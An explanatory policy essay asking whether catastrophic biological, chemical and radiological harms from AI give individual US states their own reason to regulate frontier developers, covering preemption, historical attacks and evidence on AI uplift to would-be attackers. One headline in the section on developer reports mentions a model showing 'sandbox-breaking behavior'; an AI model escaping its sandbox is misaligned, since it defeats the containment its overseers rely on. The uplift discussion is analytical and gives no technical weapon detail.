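# Whether catastrophic biological, chemical and radiological harms from AI give states their own reason to regulate

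## The harms in question and who might regulate them

The most capable AI systems may be able to help a person make or release a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. California and New York have passed laws that address this danger, and members of Congress have proposed a national one. A system that a company builds in one place can hurt people in another, so it is not obvious which government should make the rules.

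In a simple hypothetical case, a company in state A trains an AI model. A man in state B uses the model over the internet to work out how to grow a dangerous virus. He drives to a city in state C and releases the virus there. People in C fall ill, travellers carry the infection into state D, and people die in both states.

A different stage of the harm takes place in each of these states. *Development* happens in A, where the company has its offices and staff, so officials there can demand documents and impose fines. *Use* happens in B, which can prosecute the man for what he planned and set conditions on what companies offer to people inside its borders. *Release* happens in C, whose police have the best chance of stopping the attack on the day. Only *injury* happens in D, which has the sick and the hospital bills.

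Real cases would be more complicated. The company might keep its researchers in A and its computers in a fifth state. D would seldom be only the place of injury, because the developer of a commercial model usually sells access across the country. D's legislature can regulate sales made in D, even though the sale that led to the deaths was made in B.

California enacted SB 53, its statute on frontier AI, in 2025. The text, listed in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. New York's counterpart, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a developer turned away every New York customer and kept no staff or machines in the state, the act would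 not apply to it, though its model could still help start an epidemic that killed New Yorkers. Both legislatures defined a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident) and put no condition on where the victims are. So a state's legal authority over a developer comes from development or use, but its most obvious reason to regulate is injury, which may happen in a different place.

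### The weapons

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill people, animals or plants, according to *Biological weapons*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Past weapons programmes worked on smallpox and plague, but also on foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, and rice blast, which ruins rice crops.

The OPCW, the international body that oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, briefly defines one in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* as a chemical used to cause death or harm through its toxic properties. The treaty's longer definition covers any toxic chemical unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on the OPCW's list of choking agents but is also an ordinary industrial chemical. Toxins such as ricin, a poison from castor beans, count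 as both chemical and biological weapons. But a toxin does not multiply or pass from one victim to the next, so in terms of how far the harm would spread, ricin belongs with the chemicals.

Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material. The best-known kind is the dirty bomb, which combines a conventional explosive with radioactive material, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* adds that an attacker could disperse the material without an explosion. The NRC says most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and the blast would do more bodily harm than the radiation. The lasting damage would come from contaminated property, cleanup and fear. A dirty bomb therefore seems more likely to meet California's threshold by causing a billion dollars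 of damage than by causing 50 casualties.

A nuclear bomb produces an explosion millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. Statutes usually still group nuclear harms with chemical, biological and radiological ones, under the abbreviation CBRN. California and New York both wrote all four into their laws. The grouping is convenient in work on terrorism and arms control, where it originated, but it puts a contagious disease that could spread worldwide in the same category as a device that might contaminate a few city blocks. That difference in scale matters a good deal when deciding which governments have reason to regulate each harm.

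### Models, developers and uplift

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves. The report's examples, from March 2025, include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since surpassed.

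Legislators need a fixed threshold, so California and New York use the amount of computation spent on training. Under both laws, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training by the developer. Computation measures danger only indirectly, as California's legislators acknowledged when they wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. The developer is whoever trains the model or starts to train it, which excludes ordinary users and businesses that only build products on someone else's model.

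What a developer can do about misuse depends heavily on how it releases the model. Commercial models ordinarily run on the company's computers, so when the man in state B types in his questions, the company can refuse to answer, keep a record or close his account. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, explain that some developers put a model's weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that define what it can do, on the internet for anyone to download. The man could download one of these open-weight models, strip out its safety features and run it on his own machine, and nobody in state A would know. Once the weights are public, state A's regulators have little control over the model. State B's regulators are not much better placed, because there is no longer a company between the man and the model for them to regulate.

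*Uplift* is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to cause harm above what they could manage with their existing training and other tools, such as a search engine or a library. AI tools could reduce the expertise, time, money and number of attempts that work on biological weapons requires, according to a report from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is in practice.

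California and New York law already include something close to uplift. Both exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion matches uplift only loosely, because a model could, like a tutor, help someone a great deal using only published information, by choosing what matters and catching his mistakes. It is not clear how the exclusion would apply to that kind of help. The test in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was whether a harm would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that a court could often tell, since an attacker may leave no detailed record of what he asked.

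### How a federation divides power

In a federation, two levels of government each have their own powers. The United States is the main example in this debate because many of the leading developers are there and its states have acted first.

American states have a general authority, called the *police power*, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. They use it to order quarantines, license doctors and set building codes. They need no specific grant from the federal Constitution to do so, although the Constitution limits how they use the power. Congress, by contrast, has only the powers that the Constitution lists, or *enumerates*, including the powers to regulate commerce between the states, to tax and spend, and to provide for the national defence. The commerce power is broad in practice and easily covers a company that sells an AI service across the country. Few people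 therefore dispute that Congress could regulate frontier developers. The disagreement is over what the states may or should do when Congress has not acted, and how much room Congress should leave them when it does.

When valid federal and state laws conflict, federal law prevails, which is called *preemption*. Congress can preempt openly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate some subject, and courts can also find that a state law must give way because it conflicts with a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed how Congress treated earlier technologies and found that it rarely displaces the states from an entire policy area. It came close in 1978, when it barred states from regulating airline rates, routes or services. For nutrition labels, it wrote the rules itself and let the states enforce them without changing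 them. For car emissions, it overrode the states in 1967 but allowed California, which had regulated first, to seek a waiver. In most of the cases they studied, Congress also set a federal rule where it had displaced the states.

Under a gentler version, *floor preemption*, federal law removes weaker state rules and leaves more protective ones standing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a House bill on frontier developers, released an outline in November 2026 that would turn the bill's ban on new state obligations into a floor. Over the preceding year, the main attempts to override state AI laws had come from the executive branch, through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, and Alan Butler, who heads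 the privacy group EPIC, maintains that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

### The same case between countries

If A, B, C and D are countries, preemption does not arise, because no legislature sits above them. The United Nations Security Council can bind UN members on matters of peace and security, but any one of its five permanent members can block it. Otherwise, countries are bound mostly by what they have agreed to. Two widely adopted treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, prohibit the weapons themselves, but they were not written with AI models in mind.

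Country D therefore cannot ask a common legislature to tighten the rules in country A. It can regulate what A's companies sell in D, negotiate, or complain. Two questions replace the question of which level of government should decide: whether D may make rules for a company that does all its work in A, and what A owes D if A lets that company be careless. This is the version of the problem that matters for most of the world. The frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues listed in 2025 came from eight companies, five American and three Chinese. Based on that list, every country except the United States and China was in the position of B, C or D.

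### The question

Suppose now that the virus would reach every state, wherever somebody released it. Each state has a general authority to protect its residents, who would be in danger, but the danger would be the same in every state. Does each state then have its own reason to regulate the developer, or does none of them? The answer depends heavily on what it means for a reason to be a state's "own", which can mean several things. This question is separate from whether the Constitution would permit a given state law and whether the law would do any good, though people often argue about all three together.

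The position of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, illustrates the difficulty. At a Washington panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he opposed broad preemption and wanted states to keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Yet under his own Utah bill, AI companies would have to make their safety plans public, tell the state about incidents and avoid punishing staff who raise concerns. These are the same kinds of duties that California imposed with catastrophic risk in mind.

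One answer is that when a harm would affect every state alike, the states share a national reason to regulate it, and no state has a separate reason of its own. On this view, the decision should be left to Congress, as Ball and Rozenshtein would do with the regulation of AI models.

The opposite answer is that every state has a duty to protect its own residents, even from dangers they share with people elsewhere. On this view, Congress may still set a minimum, but states remain free to go further. The technology executive Weinberg proposes such a minimum for national security and cross-border harms in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*.

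## How far biological, chemical and radiological harm spreads

Both of these answers assume that the harm would reach every state wherever it began. A contagious virus could spread that far, but a chlorine cloud or a dirty bomb could not poison or irradiate people across a whole country. The claim that CBRN harms are nationwide therefore has to be checked for each kind of weapon.

How far an attack reaches also depends on what "reach" means. Its *physical* reach is wherever people catch the disease, breathe the gas or live with the contamination. Its *economic* reach includes places that lose trade or travel because of it. *Fear* changes how people behave, sometimes far from any danger. Governments also pay for a *response*, often in places where there turns out to be no threat. These four channels overlap, since frightened shoppers cause economic losses and frightened voters make the response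 more expensive. Separating them is still useful because an attack that physically harms people in one city can affect a whole country through the other three.

### Contagious disease

COVID-19 is the clearest recent case of a disease that physically reached everywhere. Officials confirmed the first American case in Washington state in January 2020, and every state had a case by 17 March, when West Virginia reported its first. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington, DC think tank CNAS, puts deaths worldwide at nearly 29 million. That figure is The Economist's estimate of excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in normal times, and is about four times the official COVID-19 toll.

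The Covid-19 pandemic caused large economic losses, and the response was expensive. Airlines in Brazil carried 81 per cent fewer passengers in the second and third quarters of 2020 than in the same quarters of 2019, and the US Congress approved roughly $4.6 trillion in relief.

Nobody has shown that COVID-19 was a weapon, and scientists still disagree about whether it came from an animal market or a laboratory accident. But a respiratory virus that people carry before they feel ill would spread in much the same way if somebody released it on purpose. CNAS points out that a more lethal or more transmissible virus would have done far more damage.

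But some contagious diseases can be contained locally. In 2014 a man who had caught Ebola in Liberia fell ill in Dallas. Two of his nurses caught it from him, but nobody else in the city did. People with Ebola spread it through bodily fluids once they have symptoms, so hospitals have a reasonable chance of isolating them in time. The claim about nationwide spread holds for diseases that spread faster than health officials can find and isolate the sick, which are a much smaller group than biological weapons as a whole.

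A disease that reaches every state may still hurt some more than others. Hawaii, which could quarantine people as they arrived, lost a far smaller share of its residents to COVID-19 than Arizona or Mississippi. The difference would be larger for an animal disease such as foot-and-mouth, which could spread from farm to farm across the country, but whose direct losses would fall on the states that raise livestock.

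### The anthrax letters

Anthrax, a serious bacterial disease, makes a useful comparison because people very rarely catch it from one another. In autumn 2001, somebody near Trenton, New Jersey, posted letters containing anthrax spores. Investigators recovered four, addressed to two news organisations in New York and two senators in Washington. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases, five of them fatal, among residents of seven east coast states.

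The disease does not pass between people, but it reached seven states because the postal system carried the spores. Twenty of the 22 people had handled mail or been in workplaces that contaminated mail passed through. Spores escaped from sealed envelopes in sorting offices and settled on other letters. One envelope that went through a New Jersey sorting machine 15 seconds after a letter to one of the senators was found contaminated in Connecticut, four miles from the home of a 94-year-old woman who died. Polyak, Macy and colleagues (2002) reported in *Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax* that spores even reached the American embassies in Lima and Vienna, in mail from the State Department.

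But very little illness resulted at these distances. The affected facilities in New Jersey and Washington handled 85 million pieces of mail after the second set of letters. Health officials then monitored hospitals serving 10.5 million people in the surrounding areas and, according to Jernigan and colleagues, found no further cases. A shared network can carry a non-contagious agent across state lines, but the agent does not multiply in transit, and in 2001 the danger fell off quickly.

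Fear of anthrax spread much further than the spores. About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics, although health officials recommended the full 60-day course for only about 10,300. Some of the others were taking them as a sensible precaution until test results came back. Offices around the country closed their mail rooms, according to Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, took 11,063 calls about bioterrorism in five weeks. *Call-Tracking Data and the Public Health Response to Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax* (Mott, Treadwell and colleagues, 2002) reports that most callers asked about vaccines. About three-quarters of the 882 calls that CDC staff passed on for investigation involved no confirmed illness, only a suspicious package or substance, or mail that had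 come through a contaminated building.

Idaho is far from Trenton and had no anthrax cases. Tengelsen, Hudson and colleagues (2002) report in *Coordinated Response to Reports of Possible Anthrax Contamination, Idaho, 2001* that the state's emergency communications centre received no biohazard calls between the start of August and 7 October, then 133 over the next twelve weeks, all about suspicious powders. Each call led to a conference call between police, health officials and others, who sent material from 50 incidents to the state laboratory. State police escorted the samples, which all tested negative. The laboratory had only three microbiologists for this work, so it trained 11 more people and ran tests around the clock.

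Something similar happened abroad. By early January, the CDC had received 130 requests for help from 70 countries and two territories, and European laboratories tested more than 4,000 threatening letters in the first month. Polyak and colleagues note that threat letters diverted staff and money from ordinary public health work, a particular problem for poorer countries.

Estimates of the total cost of the 2001 anthrax letter attacks vary. A Concordia University study put the clean-up, which included decontaminating seven buildings, at about $320 million, according to *NEWS SCAN* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. An FBI estimate was $1 billion. The lower figure may leave something out, since the study counted tests at 26 buildings, while ABC 17 News reports tests at 300 postal facilities and the purchase of 4.8 million masks and 88 million gloves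 for postal workers. Medical care cost about another $177 million, and Zacchia and Schmitt (2018), in *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks*, found that the largest share went on people who sought preventive treatment with no sign that they had been near a contaminated letter.

State and local laboratories did much of the testing during the outbreak. At its height, laboratories across the country processed more than 121,700 specimens. Public health laboratories outside the CDC, which are mostly state and local, tested 69 per cent of them.

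### The Tokyo sarin attack

In March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. More than 5,000 people went to hospitals and clinics, most of them with mild symptoms or none.

This was a very large number of patients for a chemical attack, but the physical harm stayed within one city. It reached the trains, the stations and, to some extent, the hospitals, where some staff fell ill from vapour on patients' clothes. A chemical thins out as it spreads from the place of release and nothing replenishes it, whereas each person who catches a virus produces more of it. A chemical cloud might well cross a state line if released near one (Manhattan is about a mile from New Jersey), but the attack would then be a problem for two states rather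 than all fifty.

Fear and the government's response did reach the rest of Japan. Police raided the group's premises in several prefectures two days after the attack, and within five weeks the national parliament outlawed the manufacture and possession of sarin. Japan is not a federation, though, so the law would have been national however far the harm had spread.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recounts that Aum Shinrikyo also tried to make biological weapons and failed, even with a budget in the millions of dollars. The group succeeded with chemical weapons, the kind that spreads least. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that the next attack will use a contagious weapon just because that would be the worst.

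### The Goiânia accident

No terrorist has set off a dirty bomb that contaminated a city, so the best evidence on radiological harm comes from an accident. In September 1987 two men took a radioactive source from a disused clinic in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, hoping to sell it for scrap. They broke it open at home. The scrap dealer who bought the pieces noticed that the material inside glowed blue, and friends and relatives came to look and took fragments away. About two weeks passed before anybody recognised the symptoms as radiation sickness.

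The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources* reports that four people died and 20 in all went to hospital. The main contaminated sites covered about one square kilometre. Officials evacuated 200 people from 41 houses and demolished seven. They also surveyed the whole urban area, more than 67 square kilometres, and found only one serious site they had missed. Heavy rain had scattered some of the material, but soil and fruit needed treatment only within 50 metres of the main sites.

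The authorities set up a screening station in a stadium and monitored about 112,000 people, of whom 249, or about one in 450, had radioactive material on or in their bodies. Some of this screening was necessary because nobody knew at first where the material had gone, but worry also seems to have spread far beyond the contamination itself.

Public worry made the clean-up more expensive too. The IAEA says that officials, under strong political and public pressure, set the radiation limits for the later clean-up well below what a cost-benefit analysis would have supported. These strict limits led directly to the large volume of waste, 3,500 cubic metres, or more than 275 lorry loads. More than 700 people worked on the response, including the army and the national nuclear commission, and several other countries sent experts or equipment.

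Economic harm spread over a much larger area than the contamination. Impact Assessment's *Social and economic impact of the radiological accident in Goiania, Brazil*, based on fieldwork two and eight months afterwards, describes a relatively minor accident that affected the economy of the entire state and stigmatised its whole population. The journalist Bennington-Castro reports that the stigma lasted for years. Some of this research calls for caution because its sponsor had a stake in the findings. The State of Nevada NWPO's *Goiania Incident Case Study* (1988) was written for the state's nuclear waste office while Nevada was fighting a federal plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. Its premise, that people's perception of a radiation risk can do more economic damage than the exposure, was useful to Nevada. But the IAEA, which had no such stake, also found that public pressure raised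 the costs.

The anthrax scare imposed small costs on nearly every state, including Idaho. In Brazil, by contrast, much of the economic loss stayed in Goiás because the stigma attached to people from that state in particular, even though fear made the accident national news.

### What makes a local event national

In the anthrax and Goiânia cases, the effects spread beyond the places where people fell ill mainly through fear and the cost of the response. Economic losses also spread beyond those places, but less evenly. Only COVID-19 became a nationwide event through physical spread alone.

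Whether fear and response costs should count is debatable. The costs are real, because Idaho's laboratory staff worked night shifts and could have been doing something else. A state also cannot easily avoid them, because officials have to treat a suspicious powder as dangerous until someone tests it.

However, counting these costs in full would make nearly every shocking event a nationwide harm. The September 2001 hijackers killed people at three sites, but the authorities closed the whole country's airspace. A contaminated batch of food can start a national recall after a handful of illnesses. If such effects are enough, CBRN weapons are not special, and the claim is too broad to help much in deciding who should regulate AI. The costs are also very different in size from the harm of an attack itself. Idaho's 133 calls strained a small state, but nobody there caught anthrax.

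These effects also depend on choices officials make during the crisis. Clear information can calm people, and the Brazilian authorities could have set less restrictive limits. Policy also affects an epidemic of an easily transmitted virus, but a state that did nothing would still have sick people. That seems a good reason to give physical spread the most weight, though a local attack can also cost distant states money.

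The California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk are only loosely connected to whether a harm is nationwide. The anthrax letters made 22 people ill, which is below the 50-casualty threshold. They would also fall short of the $1 billion threshold for property damage, unless the FBI's estimate is right and all of it counts. Goiânia, with 20 people in hospital, would probably fall short as well. The Tokyo attack would probably qualify, depending on how a court counted the serious injuries, even though its physical harm never spread beyond the city.

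### Spread of the harm and spread of the means

People sometimes also call AI-assisted attacks a nationwide danger because the same AI model is available everywhere. CSIS warns that policymakers may soon face bioterrorism risks from people with little technical background and access to a popular language model. CNAS similarly describes a future where wider access to biological capabilities lets individuals and small groups do enormous damage. If today's models do help attackers a good deal, someone in any state could attempt an attack, and the *means* of causing harm would have spread across the country, whether or not the *harm* from any one attack did.

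The chance that an attack happens somewhere in the United States can be very different from the chance that it harms a given state. Suppose one attack is certain to happen and is equally likely to happen in each of the 50 states. If the weapon is a chemical whose effects stay in one state, a given state has a 2 per cent chance of being harmed. If the weapon is a virus that spreads to every state, the chance is 100 per cent. Even after ten separate chemical attacks, a given state would have more than an 80 per cent chance of having escaped them all.

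Attackers choose their targets deliberately. The anthrax letters targeted the media and national politicians, and the sarin attack targeted commuters in a capital city, so New York probably faces a higher risk than Idaho. The spread of the means to attack is therefore an even weaker reason to think that every state faces the same danger.

The claim that a harm would affect the whole country wherever it began holds only if one release would hurt people throughout the country. Among the weapons discussed here, only an easily transmitted disease would clearly do that physically. The spread of the means of attack supports a weaker claim, that no state can be sure the next attack will happen somewhere else. Many ordinary products pose the same kind of risk. A car with faulty brakes may be sold in all 50 states and kill people in every one, but each crash is local.

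States have trouble controlling the spread of the means to cause harm. Police in state C can guard its subway and inspect its laboratories, but they cannot stop a man in state B from getting advice from a model that a company runs in state A. This problem is as serious for a chemical attack that would injure people only in C as it is for an epidemic, and an open-weight model would make it worse. The table below covers only how far the harm itself would spread, which is a separate question.

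| Type of harm | Physical spread | Economic losses | Fear and behaviour | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious disease (COVID-19) | Every state and most of the world, if it passes easily between people | Worldwide | Worldwide | Very large for every level of government |
| Non-contagious disease (anthrax letters) | Cases in seven states, along the path of the mail | Mainly the postal system and contaminated buildings | Nationwide and abroad | Some cost in every state, small in most |
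| Chemical attack (Tokyo) | Part of one city | Probably mostly local | Nationwide | Mostly local, plus a national investigation and a new law |
| Radiological contamination (Goiânia) | About one square kilometre | Across one state | Nationwide, with stigma against one state | Local, national and some foreign help |

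## How much AI adds to the danger

The spread of disease gives governments a reason to control dangerous pathogens. It gives them a reason to regulate AI only if AI makes an attack more likely or more deadly. Aum Shinrikyo and whoever posted the anthrax letters carried out their attacks without AI.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that successful biological attacks are very rare, partly because the people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise. AI could make such attacks more likely by supplying that expertise.

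AI models do well on written tests. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on parts of one such test, while beginners using AI models scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, which suggests that the beginners did not get all the help the models could give. An attacker would also have to do the laboratory work, for which good written answers may not be enough.

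### The trial with 153 novices

Few researchers had studied whether AI models that score well on tests help people do better laboratory work, a gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also noted. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on the question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together represent building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

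The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with access to AI models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without access (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether models help or hurt.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

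They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards and estimated that a model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value if their statistical assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase looks unlikely. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is decent evidence of a modest benefit, though an analysis that researchers choose after the fact deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance.

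The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the separate steps into one project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that AI developers set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

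### Whether newer models would help more

The trial cannot show how much a 2026 model would help, which depends on why the beginners failed. A better model might make little difference if they lacked hands-on skill, but it could make a large difference if they followed bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found that the models had given a good deal of bad advice. On one central task, the original data suggested that 56 people with models had made the right planning decisions but only 12 of them had succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used a plan that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41 per cent, a reasonable rate for beginners. The analysis also found that 2026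 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

Repeating the trial with current models might well show more uplift, but nobody appears to have published a repeat. The people who failed with a bad plan might have failed even if the plan had been good.

Other evidence is mixed. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they used models as when they had the internet alone. It also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This second claim is weaker than the one Hong and colleagues tested, that novices succeed more often with a model than without one.

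Current models have trouble deciding what to do next in a real project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five models on 20 actual decisions in drug discovery and genomics, giving them the records and asking for the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The test comes from a company seeking partners for this work. It did not involve weapons, but an attacker whose first attempt failed would need the same kind of judgment.

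### What the developers report

OpenAI has rated its leading models "High" in biology and chemistry since July 2025, as a precaution. Anthropic and Google also tightened their safeguards that year. According to Hindustan Times, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is much weaker than showing that the models do provide such help.

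Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its AI model Claude Mythos 5.1, explains the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the rare experts whose skills are the main limit on developing new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

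Anthropic has been unsure about CB-2 for some time. In June it called its finding on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before and said the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it changed its threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026), so the June and September findings may not use quite the same standard.

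Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary that quotes the company's results, describes an exercise in which expert teams used the model. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which of its ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have counted as crossing it.

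Outside checks on these findings are limited, and Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but that does not mean they confirmed the conclusion about weapons. The METR findings that Anthropic cites in its Mythos 5.1 summary were about how far the model could speed up AI research. MCNAIR did publish an outside review of the weapons finding, and noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May.

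The companies also describe the danger differently to different audiences. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could provide meaningful help to people seeking such weapons, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state-owned outlet. A company has a legal motive to disclose every danger to investors. In April, after biosecurity experts said that chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). If they are right, much of the danger might fall under the exclusion for public information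 in the California and New York laws.

Beginners may not be the main concern. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Some of these requests apparently came from foreign government laboratories, according to enikos.gr's account of a *New York Times* analysis. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that models like Claude had a relatively limited net effect on today's risk. The analysis described models trained directly on genetic data as a greater concern.

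In August, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that such models had helped design working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These models can be fairly small, so many would probably fall below the computing threshold in the California and New York laws. A state worried mainly about them would need a different statute.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

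*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that AI models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

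Models have since reached about that level on the test, but this does not mean that the risk is now 1.5 per cent. The institute later surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial, and most had expected too much from the models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median prediction that 27 per cent of participants with models would complete the central tasks, but 5.2 per cent did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 per cent. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

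The same people said they would raise the estimate to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, a fivefold uplift. Even an uplift that large would only about double their original estimate, perhaps because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a more worrying estimate. In its hypothetical scenario, the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points, and a study of how attackers would operate also finds significant results. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, or about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The 2025 trial found nothing close to a 10-point increase, though its tasks only roughly approximated making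 such a virus.

All these figures are very uncertain. In the first round of the 77-person survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is 200 times as high. The institute also counts laboratory accidents as "human-caused", so its figures cover more than terrorism.

### Chemical and radiological weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, but the automated tests in its September report are all biological, and only the exercises with human participants also cover chemistry. The AI Security Institute found rapid improvement on both chemical and biological tasks, but the striking figures in Transformer's account are about viruses and genetic engineering. There seems to be no published trial comparing beginners' chemical work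 with and without a model.

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people who work on biological risk often mention the Tokyo sarin attack, because AI could lower the barriers for similar groups. The worry is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of how much danger AI adds. The newspaper also describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants who used several AI tools for combat operations and designing explosive devices. This shows that violent groups want such help, but not how much better their weapons became.

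There is even less evidence for radiological weapons. Anthropic's September report has no section on them or on nuclear weapons. The men who stole the radioactive source at Goiânia had no idea what it was, which suggests that AI might add little to the danger. Access to the material probably matters more than knowledge, and a model cannot supply material. Until somebody tests this, including radiological harm in an AI statute is almost entirely a precaution.

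### Measured uplift and precaution

A legislature can cite good evidence that AI models help non-experts write better plans and answers in biology. It can also cite one careful trial in which 2025 models may have helped beginners a little in the laboratory. No public measurements support the claim that today's models let ordinary people make dangerous viruses, or claims about new kinds of weapon, and almost none support claims about chemical and radiological harm.

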